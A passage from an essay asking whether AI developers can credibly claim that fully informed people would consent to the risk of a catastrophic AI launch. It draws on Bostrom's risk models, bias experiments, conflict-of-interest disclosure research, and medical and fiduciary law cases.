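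Bostrom's models leave out the continuation of humanity, and he told Kulveit that this omission was lame. He also defended it by pointing out that voters and governments care more about present citizens than about distant generations. In his view, they spend far more on the current population than on climate change or nuclear waste, and they leave large debts to their successors. Another commenter answered that people can care less about the future and still care whether humanity continues.

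The philosopher Samuel Scheffler used an imaginary case that helps separate these attitudes. Everyone now alive lives out a normal life, but no more children are ever born. Since nobody dies early, there is no loss in the total remaining years of existing people. Scheffler thought most of us would be deeply distressed, and anyone distressed by this wants humanity to continue for reasons other than her own survival. Because this is still a preference of someone now alive, even a person-affecting view would include it, provided the view counted everything existing people want instead of only how long and how well they live.

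Bostrom replied that AI could help people who want a world they understand, by explaining things better and perhaps by improving their minds. He added that most technology is already a black box to most of its users. His reply may well satisfy someone who worries that she won't be able to follow what her devices are doing. But she may want people to go on understanding and running their own institutions, and a clear explanation of decisions made by AI systems wouldn't give her that.

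People also value having a say. Kulveit complained that the surgery comparison left out the patient's preferences about the decision. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that an analysis can help her. With AI, he said, we can work out the consequences separately from who ought to decide. This is a fair defence of publishing the analysis, but not of using it instead of asking people. Someone who values having a say might answer yes to "Would you vote for this?" and no to "May we do this without asking you?" If the developers don't plan to hold a vote, the claimant needs a yes to the second question.

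### How each value moves the cut-off

To see how much these omissions matter, suppose a woman has 40 years left, and a successful launch would double that to 80. If she cares only about years of life, judges the gamble by its average outcome, and has to choose now or never, her cut-off is 50%. The table measures her other values in years of her own life. The weights are invented, because nobody has measured them.

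| What she cares about | Value without AI | Value after a successful launch | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the length of her own life | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Also humanity's continuation, worth 20 years to her | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Also a world she understands, so each year after a launch is worth a quarter less | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Also having a say, so a launch without her permission costs her 10 years | 40 | 70 | 43% |
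| All three of these additions together | 60 | 70 | 14% |
| Also a sick child, whom she values as much as herself and who has two years to live without AI | 42 | 160 | 74% |
| Her own life, but with no value in years beyond the 40 she expects | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Three moderate additions together reduce her cut-off from 50% to 14%, although none of them alone takes it below 33%. But leaving out a value can also make people look less willing to take the risk than they are. The mother of the sick child would accept a 70% risk that a woman who cared only about herself would refuse. If the child were healthy, with 60 years left, and a launch would double that too, the mother's cut-off would stay at 50%.

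Some commitments don't fit in the table. A woman whose religion forbids gambling with other people's lives would refuse at every level of risk, however many extra years she was offered. A parent might refuse to accept even a small chance of her child's death for any extension of her own life. The claimant can express such commitments in years only by assuming that people would trade them away for a long enough life, which is one of the things he is supposed to show.

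The assumption matters most when the promised life is very long. If a launch would give her 1,400 years of life instead of 80, the woman who values humanity's continuation at 20 years of her own life has a cut-off of about 96%. For the cut-off to fall to 50%, she would have to value it at 1,320 years. A claimant who promises people enough extra life can make almost any other value look negligible.

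The table also helps explain Jones's remark that many people don't treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. For someone who cares only about her own life, the two are the same if the victims are random, because her chance of dying is 10% either way. For the woman who also values humanity's continuation at 20 years of her own life, the death of a random tenth of the population is equivalent to an average loss of 4 years, and a 10% chance of extinction to a loss of 6, so she isn't making an arithmetic mistake when she treats the risk of extinction as worse.

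One of Bostrom's readers tested his timing model in a similar way, starting from a 20% risk that safety work cuts by 10% each year. In the original model, the best plan is to wait eight months, which gives people an average of about 1,120 more years of life. The reader then supposed that people would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of all future generations. They could then wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 more years. By then, the risk would have fallen to about 6%, but roughly a quarter of the people now alive would have died.

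The reader calls this method crude, and it doesn't show that people would make the sacrifice. But the result is a useful check on claims about consent, since even a small concern for future generations could change the answer from "launch this year" to "wait a decade".

### Mistakes and differences in values

Häggström doubts that most people have anything like the preferences in Bostrom's models. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000. He predicts that she would rudely ask what he had been smoking rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Someone who wanted a rapid launch could reply that the woman is confused about her true preferences, so overriding her answer doesn't disrespect them. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he does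 oppose giving people radical life extension when doing so carries a 95% probability that everyone dies.

He also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which he would require from a solid majority of the world's population. In comments on LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that it would be highly misleading to say his simplest model shows a 97% risk to be "acceptable". He said it shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. But his table of these cut-offs is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", so readers could reasonably think he was recommending a launch at such risks. Bostrom accepted that people would probably quote the paper without its qualifications.

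Häggström is also predicting what people would say. He doesn't report a survey, and a first reaction to a strange question is not an informed answer. Some of the people who swore at him might accept a small risk after thinking about a parent with dementia. But his objection to paternalism doesn't depend on his prediction, because if people do refuse, anyone who calls them confused has to identify the confusion.

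In a footnote, Bostrom lists several reasons why people's stated preferences may not match their narrow self-interest. Some of these reasons are mistakes and others are not, so they need different treatment.

| Why a stated preference may differ from narrow self-interest | Example | What a claimant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Different factual beliefs | She thinks AI could never slow aging | Offer evidence, which may not convince her |
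| Concern for other people | She wants her grandchild to be safe | Leave it alone |
| Concern for future generations | She wants humanity to continue | Leave it alone |
| Personal ambition | A developer wants fame or profit from a launch | Leave it alone, but not assume that others share it |
| Misunderstanding of her own interests | She imagines centuries of frailty | Correct the picture and ask again |
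| Social pressure | She is ashamed to admit that she wants an early launch | Let her answer in private |

"Misunderstanding of her own interests" is the easiest of these to abuse, because a claimant can apply it to anyone who disagrees with him. To justify a correction, he should name the false belief and show that it affects her choice. He also needs reason to think she would accept the correction as an improvement to her own thinking. Correcting Lonnie would pass this test, because he wants to feel better, is wrong about what milk will do, and would probably be grateful to know.

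Suppose a woman refuses the gamble because she thinks she would spend the extra centuries in a nursing home. She has misunderstood the offer, since Bostrom's scenario assumes that she would be healthy. If she changes her answer when she learns this, her values are still the same. But if she says that a life of 1,000 years would no longer be a human life, she has made no factual error that anyone can point to. Bostrom asks why extra years should stop being valuable just because seventy have passed. This is a good question and might persuade her, but anyone who counts her as accepting before it does has replaced her values with his own.

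Opponents of AI have to follow the same rule. A man with a fatal illness might accept a 50% risk of catastrophe for a chance at a cure. If he thinks the cure would arrive within a month of a launch, opponents can show him evidence that drug trials take years. But they can't call him confused for caring more about his own survival than about future generations. They can still argue that he has no right to impose the risk on everyone else, but that doesn't change what he would consent to.

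Sometimes a person is clearly mistaken but no fact shows where. She might accept a launch if told that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving it, but refuse the same launch if told that humanity has a 10% chance of dying out. Her two answers conflict, and learning more about AI won't help her decide which one to give up. She has to settle that herself, because a claimant who settles it for her can choose whichever answer supports his claim.

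## How profit and optimism distort the estimate

Someone who claims to know what fully informed people would consent to can be wrong without lying or realizing it. If he stands to gain from AI, he may come to believe that the danger is smaller than the evidence suggests. He may also assume that other people are as willing to take risks as he is, or that they want what he wants.

These errors add up. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise make a woman's life 1.1 times as good. Life without AI is worth 1 to her and death 0, and her caution is represented by r(p) = p². The gamble is then worth 0.9² × 1.1, or about 0.89, so she refuses. The table shows what a claimant would predict if he put the risk at 7%, assumed that she maximizes expected value, or assumed that her life would become 1.2 times as good because he values what AI brings more than she does.

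| The claimant's error | Predicted value of the gamble | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | Refuse |
| Beliefs (7% risk) | 0.95 | Refuse |
| Attitude to risk (averages) | 0.99 | Refuse |
| Values (1.2 times as good) | 0.97 | Refuse |
| Beliefs and attitude to risk | 1.02 | Accept |
| Beliefs and values | 1.04 | Accept |
| Attitude to risk and values | 1.08 | Accept |
| All three | 1.12 | Accept |

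It takes at least two errors to change the prediction, and any two will do so. The claimant could therefore reverse the prediction of her answer while defending each of his assumptions as reasonable.

### Same evidence, different predictions

The best evidence on hopeful beliefs comes from experiments about lawsuits. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating a settlement, each guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages awarded, and earned a dollar if the guess was within $5,000. The judge had awarded $30,560. Across this series of experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'.

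Some participants learned their role before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guess. The second group had no side to favour while reading or guessing, and they settled more often. The role seems to bias people as they read. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. In a related experiment, reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side.

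The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, used computers to repeat the 1995 experiment. Participants who learned their role early were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller, and the Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments fully explained the fall in settlements.

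*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a strong bias in a larger study and a different setting, a class exercise in which 391 law students argued an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. In each group of three, one student represented the government, one the defendant, and one played the judge. The students then predicted anonymously who would win the real case. More than half of those assigned to the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those assigned to the defendant, and the share among judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Longer work on a case doesn't seem to remove the bias, since Spamann cites an earlier study that found it in students who had typically spent over 30 hours preparing.

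Half of the students in two semesters also saw a reminder that they were now giving their opinion as a "neutral, sober observer", but it had no detectable effect. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had more success when they asked some of their 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the judge's award. The average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions was $4,676 for these students and $21,783 for the rest, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In their earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. People expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

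So a developer who promises to be objective has done little to correct his bias. A list of the strongest reasons people might refuse the gamble would be more useful, and others could check whether he had taken it seriously. However, the economist Autor (2006) warns in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the students in the listing experiment were inexperienced, had little at stake and may have guessed what the researchers wanted.

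### Whether money is the cause

People can make biased estimates without profiting from them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, divided 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company and an agent for each. The agents first gave advice in their roles. They then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the experts' figure of $14 million.

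The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents earned more if their side got a better price, some hoped for further business from their client, and some received a fixed fee. The agents on a fixed fee were biased too, even though they had no financial reason to favour their side. The size of the bias didn't differ significantly between the payment schemes, but there were only 56 agents across the three schemes, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

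The agents knew that their roles had influenced them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $130,000 on average, but the valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a second experiment, in which every agent received a fixed fee, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right.

Professional training may not protect people either. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also gave five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Years of experience made no difference. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts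 of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction" because professionals often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

None of these participants built AI, so the results can only suggest how developers think. If the results do apply to developers, a researcher at an AI company who gave up her shares might still judge its plans too kindly, because she would still have her colleagues and her years of work there. Excluding people with a financial interest would then leave some of the bias.

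### Guessing what strangers would choose

A person can also misjudge others by assuming they would choose as he would. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused estimated that only 33% would.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that this pattern can be rational. If you know nothing about other students, your own choice is a sample of one, which is some evidence of what they would choose. Laplace's standard statistical rule adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the answers you have. Someone who agreed would then estimate that two-thirds of students would agree, and someone who refused would estimate one-third, which is very close to what the students said. But Krueger and Clement found in 1994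 that people still gave their own answer too much weight after learning how others had answered.

Laplace's rule also assumes that you are a random member of the group. A developer who predicts what the public would accept is far from a random member of the public, since he chose to spend his career on a technology he thinks might kill everyone. His willingness to take the risk is therefore very weak evidence about whether the public would accept it.

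People make a different mistake when they predict others' attitudes to risk. *A Fundamental Prediction Error* (Hsee and Weber, 1997) found that students expected other students to take more risks than they would take themselves. The difference largely disappeared when they predicted the choice of a specific person sitting near them. *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* (Faro and Rottenstreich, 2006) found that people's guesses about others are too close to risk neutrality. People underestimate how cautious others are about gambles that most people dislike, and how daring others are about gambles that most people like.

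A claimant who takes big risks may therefore not assume that everyone is like him, but he could still overestimate what they would accept. In the gamble on 60 years instead of 40, the cut-off is 18% for someone with r(p) = p² and 33% for someone who goes by averages. A claimant whose guess fell between them, at r(p) = p<sup>1.5</sup>, would predict a cut-off of 24%. At a risk of 20%, he would say that the first person consents, when that person would refuse. The "fully informed person" is also an abstraction, about as far as possible from a particular person in the next seat. This is an inference from studies of gambles for money, and nobody knows how large the error would be for a risk of extinction. Critics of AI would be prone to the same error.

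Developers may easily project their own values onto the public. A developer who hopes to see cancer cured or the open problems of physics solved may find it hard to imagine that an informed person would rather keep the world she knows. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, 47% of AI experts but only 11% of American adults were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. This gap may come partly from the experts' knowledge and partly from their own desires.

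### Unequal gains

A developer and a member of the public can agree on every probability, have the same attitude to risk and want the same things, and still be right to give different answers about whether to accept a launch. Suppose both believe that the launch carries a 10% risk of death, and both judge it by its expected value, counting their current life as 1 and death as 0. If the launch succeeds, the developer's life becomes 1.5 times as good, so the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 to him, and he accepts. The other person's life becomes only 1.05 times as good, so the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 to her, and she refuses.

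Someone whose life would become m times as good would accept a risk of up to 1 − 1/m. The limit is 33% for the developer and just under 5% for the other person. At any risk between these figures, the developer can sincerely say that a reasonable person would accept, because he is reasonable and would accept it himself. His mistake is to assume that the reasonable person he imagines would benefit as much as he would.

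The reply that developers would die too has the same problem. Both people in the example face exactly the same risk of death, but only one accepts it. The driver in Häggström's taxi would likewise go into the river with his passengers. The developers' exposure does give them a strong reason to avoid accidents, and it shows that they aren't endangering others from a safe distance.

It is hard to say how much developers stand to gain. Karpf says Anthropic is advertising a potential market of $30 trillion to investors, but that is a sales pitch, not a forecast of profit. Still, if the owners of one company earned 1% of it, they would share $300 billion. Divided among everyone in the world, the same sum would come to less than $40 each. Other people would benefit from using the products, some of them enormously if AI cured their illness, but the owners would get those benefits as well as the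 money.

More money might not improve a rich developer's life very much, though. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, someone who already consumes 100 times the average would accept a risk of no more than 0.14% to consume 100 times more. With a γ of 1, he would accept about 30%. So a very rich developer who takes a large personal risk for money is much less cautious than most people, and a poor guide to what they would choose. He may also be taking the risk for things other than money, such as a longer life, fame, or the satisfaction of finishing what he started.

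Experts also expect to benefit more from AI than the public does. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had presented or published work at AI conferences. Among the experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and 15% expected it to harm them, compared with 43% of the public. Both groups could be right about themselves, because someone with valuable AI skills has more to gain than someone whose employer might replace her with AI.

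In the same survey, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. As Spamann explains for his law students, two groups who disagree about the same question can't both be accurate, but the disagreement doesn't show which of them is biased. Here, either the experts might be too hopeful or the public too gloomy.

### What AI developers say about the danger

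In their public estimates, developers don't consistently give lower probabilities of catastrophe than other researchers, which we might expect them to do if profit made them underestimate the danger. Amodei and Hubinger, both at Anthropic, give estimates at least as high as the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, while LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, puts the danger close to zero. People can therefore cite individual estimates to argue either that the industry plays down the risk or that it exaggerates it.

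Three well-known people are not a representative sample, and AI Impacts' survey can't settle the question because it probably underrepresents employees of the leading companies. Pew asked experts a different question, how much confidence they had in American companies to develop AI responsibly, and found that 60% of those at universities had little or none, compared with 39% of those at companies. The gap could reflect bias in favour of one's employer, but it could also arise because people who trust AI companies are more likely to work for them, or because insiders have seen safety work that outsiders haven't. Spamann raises the same difficulty about real lawyers, who can choose which side to represent. His experiment avoids it by assigning sides at random, but researchers can't randomly assign people to found AI companies.

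Coxon is only one witness, but if he is right that Anthropic's executives express fear in private and sound calmer in the press, profit has distorted what they say more than what they believe. In the experiment with buyers and sellers, people's private valuations were biased too. That kind of bias is harder to correct, because a developer who has talked himself into a low estimate doesn't know it is wrong, whereas one who is hiding his estimate could disclose it at any time.

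Developers also see unreleased systems and failed tests that outsiders don't, so their estimates of what AI can do deserve extra weight. But they can't learn from these how much risk a farmer in Kenya would accept or what she would want in return. Having more information also doesn't protect them from bias. In each lawsuit experiment, the two sides read the same file and were still biased.

Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026 is the best evidence that developers don't simply say what serves their commercial interests. A company that slows down may lose revenue and give its rivals time to catch up, so a chief executive who asks for this is more credible than one who asks for permission to speed up. Altman and Musk publicly agreed, which is further evidence that not everyone stays silent to protect profits.

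But a company loses much less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too, and the leading companies might even benefit if the rules held back newcomers. They could also sincerely prefer rules that suit them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Loewenstein and his colleagues found motivated bias in how doctors and financial planners view the conflict-of-interest rules for their own professions. He concluded that professionals should help draft such rules, but that was no reason to let them write the rules alone.

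Amodei's call is also weak evidence of how much risk he thinks people would accept. As in Bostrom's timing model, someone can want to go more slowly and still expect people to accept a large risk at the end of the wait. If anything, the call weakens the claim that people would consent to the present pace, because Amodei knows the technology well and would himself choose a slower one.

### Whether disclosure helps

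The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. A developer could tell people that he will profit if they accept the risk. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can backfire. In the experiment, as described in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021), advisers estimated the value of a jar of coins for people who earned more if their own guesses were accurate. When advisers disclosed that they gained from high guesses, their advice could become more exaggerated, and listeners didn't discount it enough. Cain and his colleagues think that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning, and also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. Their later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examines both explanations.

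Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence supports a 6% risk of catastrophe and a woman would accept a risk of up to 4.9%. A developer who has not disclosed his stake tells her that the risk is 5%. She believes him and refuses. If he disclosed his stake and then felt free to say 3%, she might raise his figure by half, to 4.5%, and accept. She would have corrected for his bias and still accepted a risk above her limit, and he could truthfully say that she knew about his interest when she agreed. Knowing about his conflict of interest isn't enough. She would also have to know how much it biases his estimate, and the experiments suggest that he doesn't know this himself.

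Other experiments are more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A hopeful developer isn't lying on purpose, so his listeners have less information to judge him by. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Deck and Tracy report that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug. They also report that a federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment from drug companies to doctors, and led to larger payments to fewer doctors.

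Deck and Tracy also suggest that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition can keep an adviser honest about the number of coins in a jar because someone can count them, but nobody can check a 3% risk of extinction this way. If humanity survives, an adviser who said 3% and one who said 30% can both claim to have been right, and if humanity goes extinct, no clients can switch to the more accurate adviser.

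### Interested critics

Critics of AI have interests too. Soares co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and safety researchers may find it easier to raise money when people are frightened. A critic may have spent years among people who share her fears, and the agents on a fixed fee show that people can adopt their own side's views without a financial incentive. If she claims that informed people would refuse any risk of catastrophe, she may be projecting her own caution onto them. She should have to list the best reasons for accepting the risk, just as the developer should have to list the best reasons for refusing it.

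A developer who wrongly claims that people would accept the risk may expose billions of them to a danger they would have refused. A critic who wrongly claims they would refuse can stop him only if governments listen to her. If they do, people whom AI would have cured could die because of her mistake, so governments should examine her claim as carefully as his.

A person with a financial stake can still be right. If a developer argues that a safety test works, other researchers can examine his argument and repeat the test, so his shares in the company don't affect the result. But they have no such way to check his claim about what eight billion people would choose under conditions none of them has ever been in. They have to rely on his judgment of other people, which is the thing his stake is most likely to have affected.

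## How medicine and law keep interested parties from deciding

A person can have a non-financial stake in someone else's answer. In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), decided by the Court of Appeals of Kentucky, the interested party was a mother of two sons, one of whom was dying.

### Two families who needed a kidney

Tommy Strunk was 28 and dying of kidney disease. Doctors tested his parents and other relatives, and the only suitable donor was his brother Jerry, who was 27, had an IQ of about 35 and lived in a state institution. Their mother was also Jerry's legal guardian, and she asked the courts to let surgeons take one of his kidneys. The judges allowed it by four votes to three.

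The majority invoked the rule of substituted judgment, which English judges had developed for decisions about money. In 1816 they held that a court could use a mentally incompetent man's estate to support his needy brother. In 1840, after the Earl of Carysfort had lost his reason, the Lord Chancellor granted a pension to the earl's retired servant. Nobody could produce evidence of the earl's wishes, but the Lord Chancellor was "satisfied" that he would have approved. The Kentucky judges extended the rule from a person's property to his body.

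Jerry's case was harder than the earl's. The earl had presumably spent years as a competent adult, so people could at least guess from how he had lived. Jerry had never been able to make a decision of this kind. (Massachusetts judges met the same difficulty in 1977, when they applied substituted judgment to Joseph Saikewicz, a cancer patient who had never been competent either.)

In practice, the Kentucky majority hardly tried to work out what Jerry would have chosen. They relied on a lower court's finding that the operation was in his best interests, because he depended on Tommy emotionally and would suffer more from losing him than from losing a kidney. A psychiatrist testified that Tommy's death would be "extremely traumatic" for Jerry, and the state's Department of Mental Health supported the transplant. The danger to Jerry was also small, and the judges cited doctors who put a donor's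 risk at 0.05% for the operation and 0.07% in later life, or about 1 in 830 altogether.

The majority did limit who could approve the operation. Neither the mother, as Jerry's guardian, nor the county court had that power. Only a court with broader powers to protect people who can't protect themselves did. Jerry also had a guardian ad litem, someone a court appoints to represent a person in a single case. Throughout the case, this guardian disputed the court's power to authorize the operation.

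Judge Steinfeld, who dissented, wrote that the case reminded him of the Nazi government's experiments on human beings. He thought the family's motives were beyond reproach, but he didn't trust the evidence that the operation would benefit Jerry. He called opinions about psychological trauma "most nebulous", pointed out that the transplant might fail, and noted that the family could still try a less compatible donor or a kidney from someone who had died. He would have required conclusive proof of a significant benefit to Jerry.

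Steinfeld said it was common knowledge that losing a close relative has no major impact on a six-year-old. That claim is doubtful, and he cited no evidence for it. But he had good reason to be suspicious of the alleged benefit, because the family had to find some way in which Jerry gained from the operation, and all of them wanted to find one.

Six years later, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin refused a similar request in *In Re Guardianship of Pescinski* (1975). Richard Pescinski was 39, had catatonic schizophrenia, and had been a committed mental patient since 1958. His sister Elaine, a mother of six, had lost both kidneys and was close to death. Another sister, Janice, had become Richard's guardian at her own request, and she asked for permission to have him tested as a donor. The tests showed that he was suitable.

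The trial judge thought it "inescapable" that Richard would have consented if competent, but held that the court had no power to approve the operation. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin agreed that no court in the state had this power. It declined to adopt substituted judgment, and found that Richard had not consented and that nobody had shown the operation would benefit him.

The trial judge's prediction was less certain than he made it sound. Richard's competent brother, Ralph, declined to give Elaine a kidney. Ralph had reasons that didn't apply to Richard, including a dairy farm, ten children and health problems, so Richard might well have answered differently. Still, Ralph was the only Pescinski brother who could answer, and when he refused, nobody suggested taking his kidney without his consent.

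Justice Day, dissenting, called Jerry Strunk's supposed psychological benefit "pretty thin soup", but he also thought the Wisconsin majority had condemned Richard to be "always a receiver, a taker, but never a giver". This objection is serious because if guardians may do only what benefits the patient, the law treats him as someone who would never make a sacrifice for his sister.

Day would have allowed a transplant under six conditions. The recipient had to be facing death without it, and her family had to have made reasonable efforts to find a kidney elsewhere. The donor had to be a close blood relative, in good health, likely to have consented if competent, and at minimal risk from the operation.

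Predicted consent is only one of Day's conditions, and the Kentucky majority also required a finding of benefit. So none of the opinions in the two cases would have let surgeons take a kidney merely because the donor would have agreed. If the operation had carried a 10% risk of death, Day's conditions would have ruled it out, however confident he was that Richard would have consented.

### Excluding people with a stake

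Most decisions for patients never reach a court, so some laws exclude interested people in advance. The Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 2023, a model law that US states can adopt, limits who may serve as a surrogate, a person who decides for a patient who can't. People who own, run or work for a nursing home generally can't serve as surrogates for its residents unless they are family. This excludes even a nurse who has looked after a resident for years and may know her wishes better than a distant nephew does, because the nurse's employer may gain or lose from the decision and nobody can easily check whether this has influenced her.

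Organ transplants involve a sharper conflict, because a surgeon whose patient needs a heart has a strong reason to hope that a possible donor is dead. Under the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, another model law, the doctor who determines the time of death may not take part in removing or transplanting the organs.

US Medicare rules require hospitals that transplant organs from living donors to provide those donors with an independent advocate who is not routinely involved in transplants. The advocate's job is to protect the donor, even when others are focused on the recipient. The advocate can still work for the hospital, which earns money from transplants.

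Agents in the valuation experiment favoured their own clients even when paid a fixed fee, so someone whose role is to represent the donor will probably lean toward the donor. Consistent with this, the guardians ad litem for Jerry Strunk and Richard Pescinski both opposed what the families wanted, although two cases are weak evidence.

This evidence is indirect because it doesn't show that excluding employees or appointing advocates brings decisions closer to what patients would have wanted. That would be hard to measure, since the patients often can't say. The exclusions also miss many conflicts. Because they exempt family, they bar a nursing home's manager but allow a son who expects to inherit, and they wouldn't exclude a mother in Mrs. Strunk's position.

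### Taking away the profit

The law can't exclude everyone with a stake, because some of them have skills or information that nobody else has. Trustees and company directors are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act for someone else's benefit. They may manage other people's affairs, but they may not keep any profit they make from the position unless those people agree.

The classic English case is *Keech v. Sandford*, from 1726. A trustee held a lease of a market's profits for a child. He asked the landlord to renew it for the child, and when the landlord refused, he took the new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor didn't accuse him of fraud, but ordered him to hand over the lease and the profits he had made from it. The Chancellor admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind" who couldn't have the lease, but reasoned that if trustees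 could take leases for themselves whenever a landlord refused, few leases would be renewed for the people they served.

Suppose the lease is worth £100, and there is an 80% chance that the landlord will renew it for the child if the trustee argues hard, but only a 50% chance if he asks half-heartedly. If the trustee may take the lease himself after a refusal, he can expect £50 from asking half-heartedly and £20 from arguing hard, so doing his job well costs him £30. If he has to give up any lease he gets, doing his job well costs him nothing. A judge who wasn't in the room would struggle to find out how hard he had argued.

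The rule is much harder to defend in *Boardman v Phipps*, where the fiduciary seems to have helped everyone. Thomas Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a badly run textile company. He and Tom Phipps, a beneficiary of the trust, concluded that the company needed new owners. The trust had neither the power nor the money to buy more shares. The House of Lords' *Phipps v Boardman* (1966) also records that Wilfred Fox, an accountant and the most active trustee, said he wouldn't consider buying them "under any circumstances". Boardman and Phipps therefore bought shares with their own money, gained control and sold off parts of the business, which made a large profit for both them and the trust.

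Fox testified that he didn't know whether they had asked for his consent, but that he was "only too glad" about the plan. The other trustees understood less. In the Court of Appeal's *Phipps v Boardman* (1965), Lord Denning recounted how Mrs. Noble, the daughter of the man who had left the estate, wrote to ask where the money was coming from and guessed it was the trust fund. Boardman corrected her the next day, and she didn't reply. Her mother, the third trustee, was in her eighties and had dementia, and the two men never asked for her consent. They also didn't tell Tom's brother Anthony, another beneficiary. Anthony sued for his share of the profits and won in every court, although the House of Lords split three to two.

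Boardman would have had a strong case if he could have relied on hypothetical consent. Fox welcomed the purchase, Mrs. Noble trusted Boardman completely, and the trust had no use for the opportunity. But the majority would have accepted only the defence that the trustees had actually known what the two men were doing and agreed to it. Mrs. Noble's confidence in Boardman also counts against him to some extent, because if he had asked for her agreement, she would have been relying on the advice of the man who stood to profit from it.

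Seven judges of the UK Supreme Court considered the complaint that this is unfair in *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025). Three men had worked for companies that were helping a dead Georgian businessman's family recover his fortune. They left, took over the work themselves and made a net profit of $179 million. They asked to keep whatever they would have earned if they had behaved properly. The trial judge had found that, if they had, the parties would most likely have agreed to give the men half of the profits.

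This was much better evidence of hypothetical consent than a claimant can usually offer. A judge with no stake in the answer had reached it after a long trial with evidence from both sides. The Supreme Court still gave the judge's finding no weight. The men kept 25% of the profits as an allowance for their work, skill and risk, and had to pay the remaining $134 million with interest.

One explanation for why courts ignore consent that would probably have been given is that, as Lord Leggatt wrote, it would often be impossible to determine whether a conflict of interest had affected a fiduciary's conduct or judgment. But this doesn't explain why a court should ignore good evidence of hypothetical consent. Lord Briggs, who wrote for the majority, pointed out that courts constantly work out what would have happened in other circumstances, for example when they calculate damages for a broken contract.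 He denied that the difficulty of doing so had anything to do with the rule.

His own reason was deterrence. A fiduciary who could keep his profit by proving later that he would have received permission would have less reason to ask for it. If only actual consent counts, he has to ask while the other person can still refuse. She must agree, with full information, that he may keep the profit, so merely disclosing his interest doesn't meet the standard.

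Lord Briggs also noted that the fiduciary is more likely than the person he serves to know the facts needed to settle such a dispute. She would have to start an expensive lawsuit and argue about a hypothetical situation about which he has most of the information, a risk few people would take.

The rule can still punish people who have done nothing dishonest. Boardman did difficult work that nobody else was going to do, and the trust would have been poorer if the rule had deterred him. Lord Briggs replied that judges can reward such people with an allowance, as they did in Boardman's case, and that anyone who wants to keep a profit can ask for consent first. But the allowance is uncertain, which Lord Briggs considered an advantage because a predictable one would weaken the rule's deterrent effect. Honest fiduciaries face that uncertainty along with dishonest ones. Asking first doesn't always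 work either, since some people can't consent, such as the child in *Keech*, who was too young.

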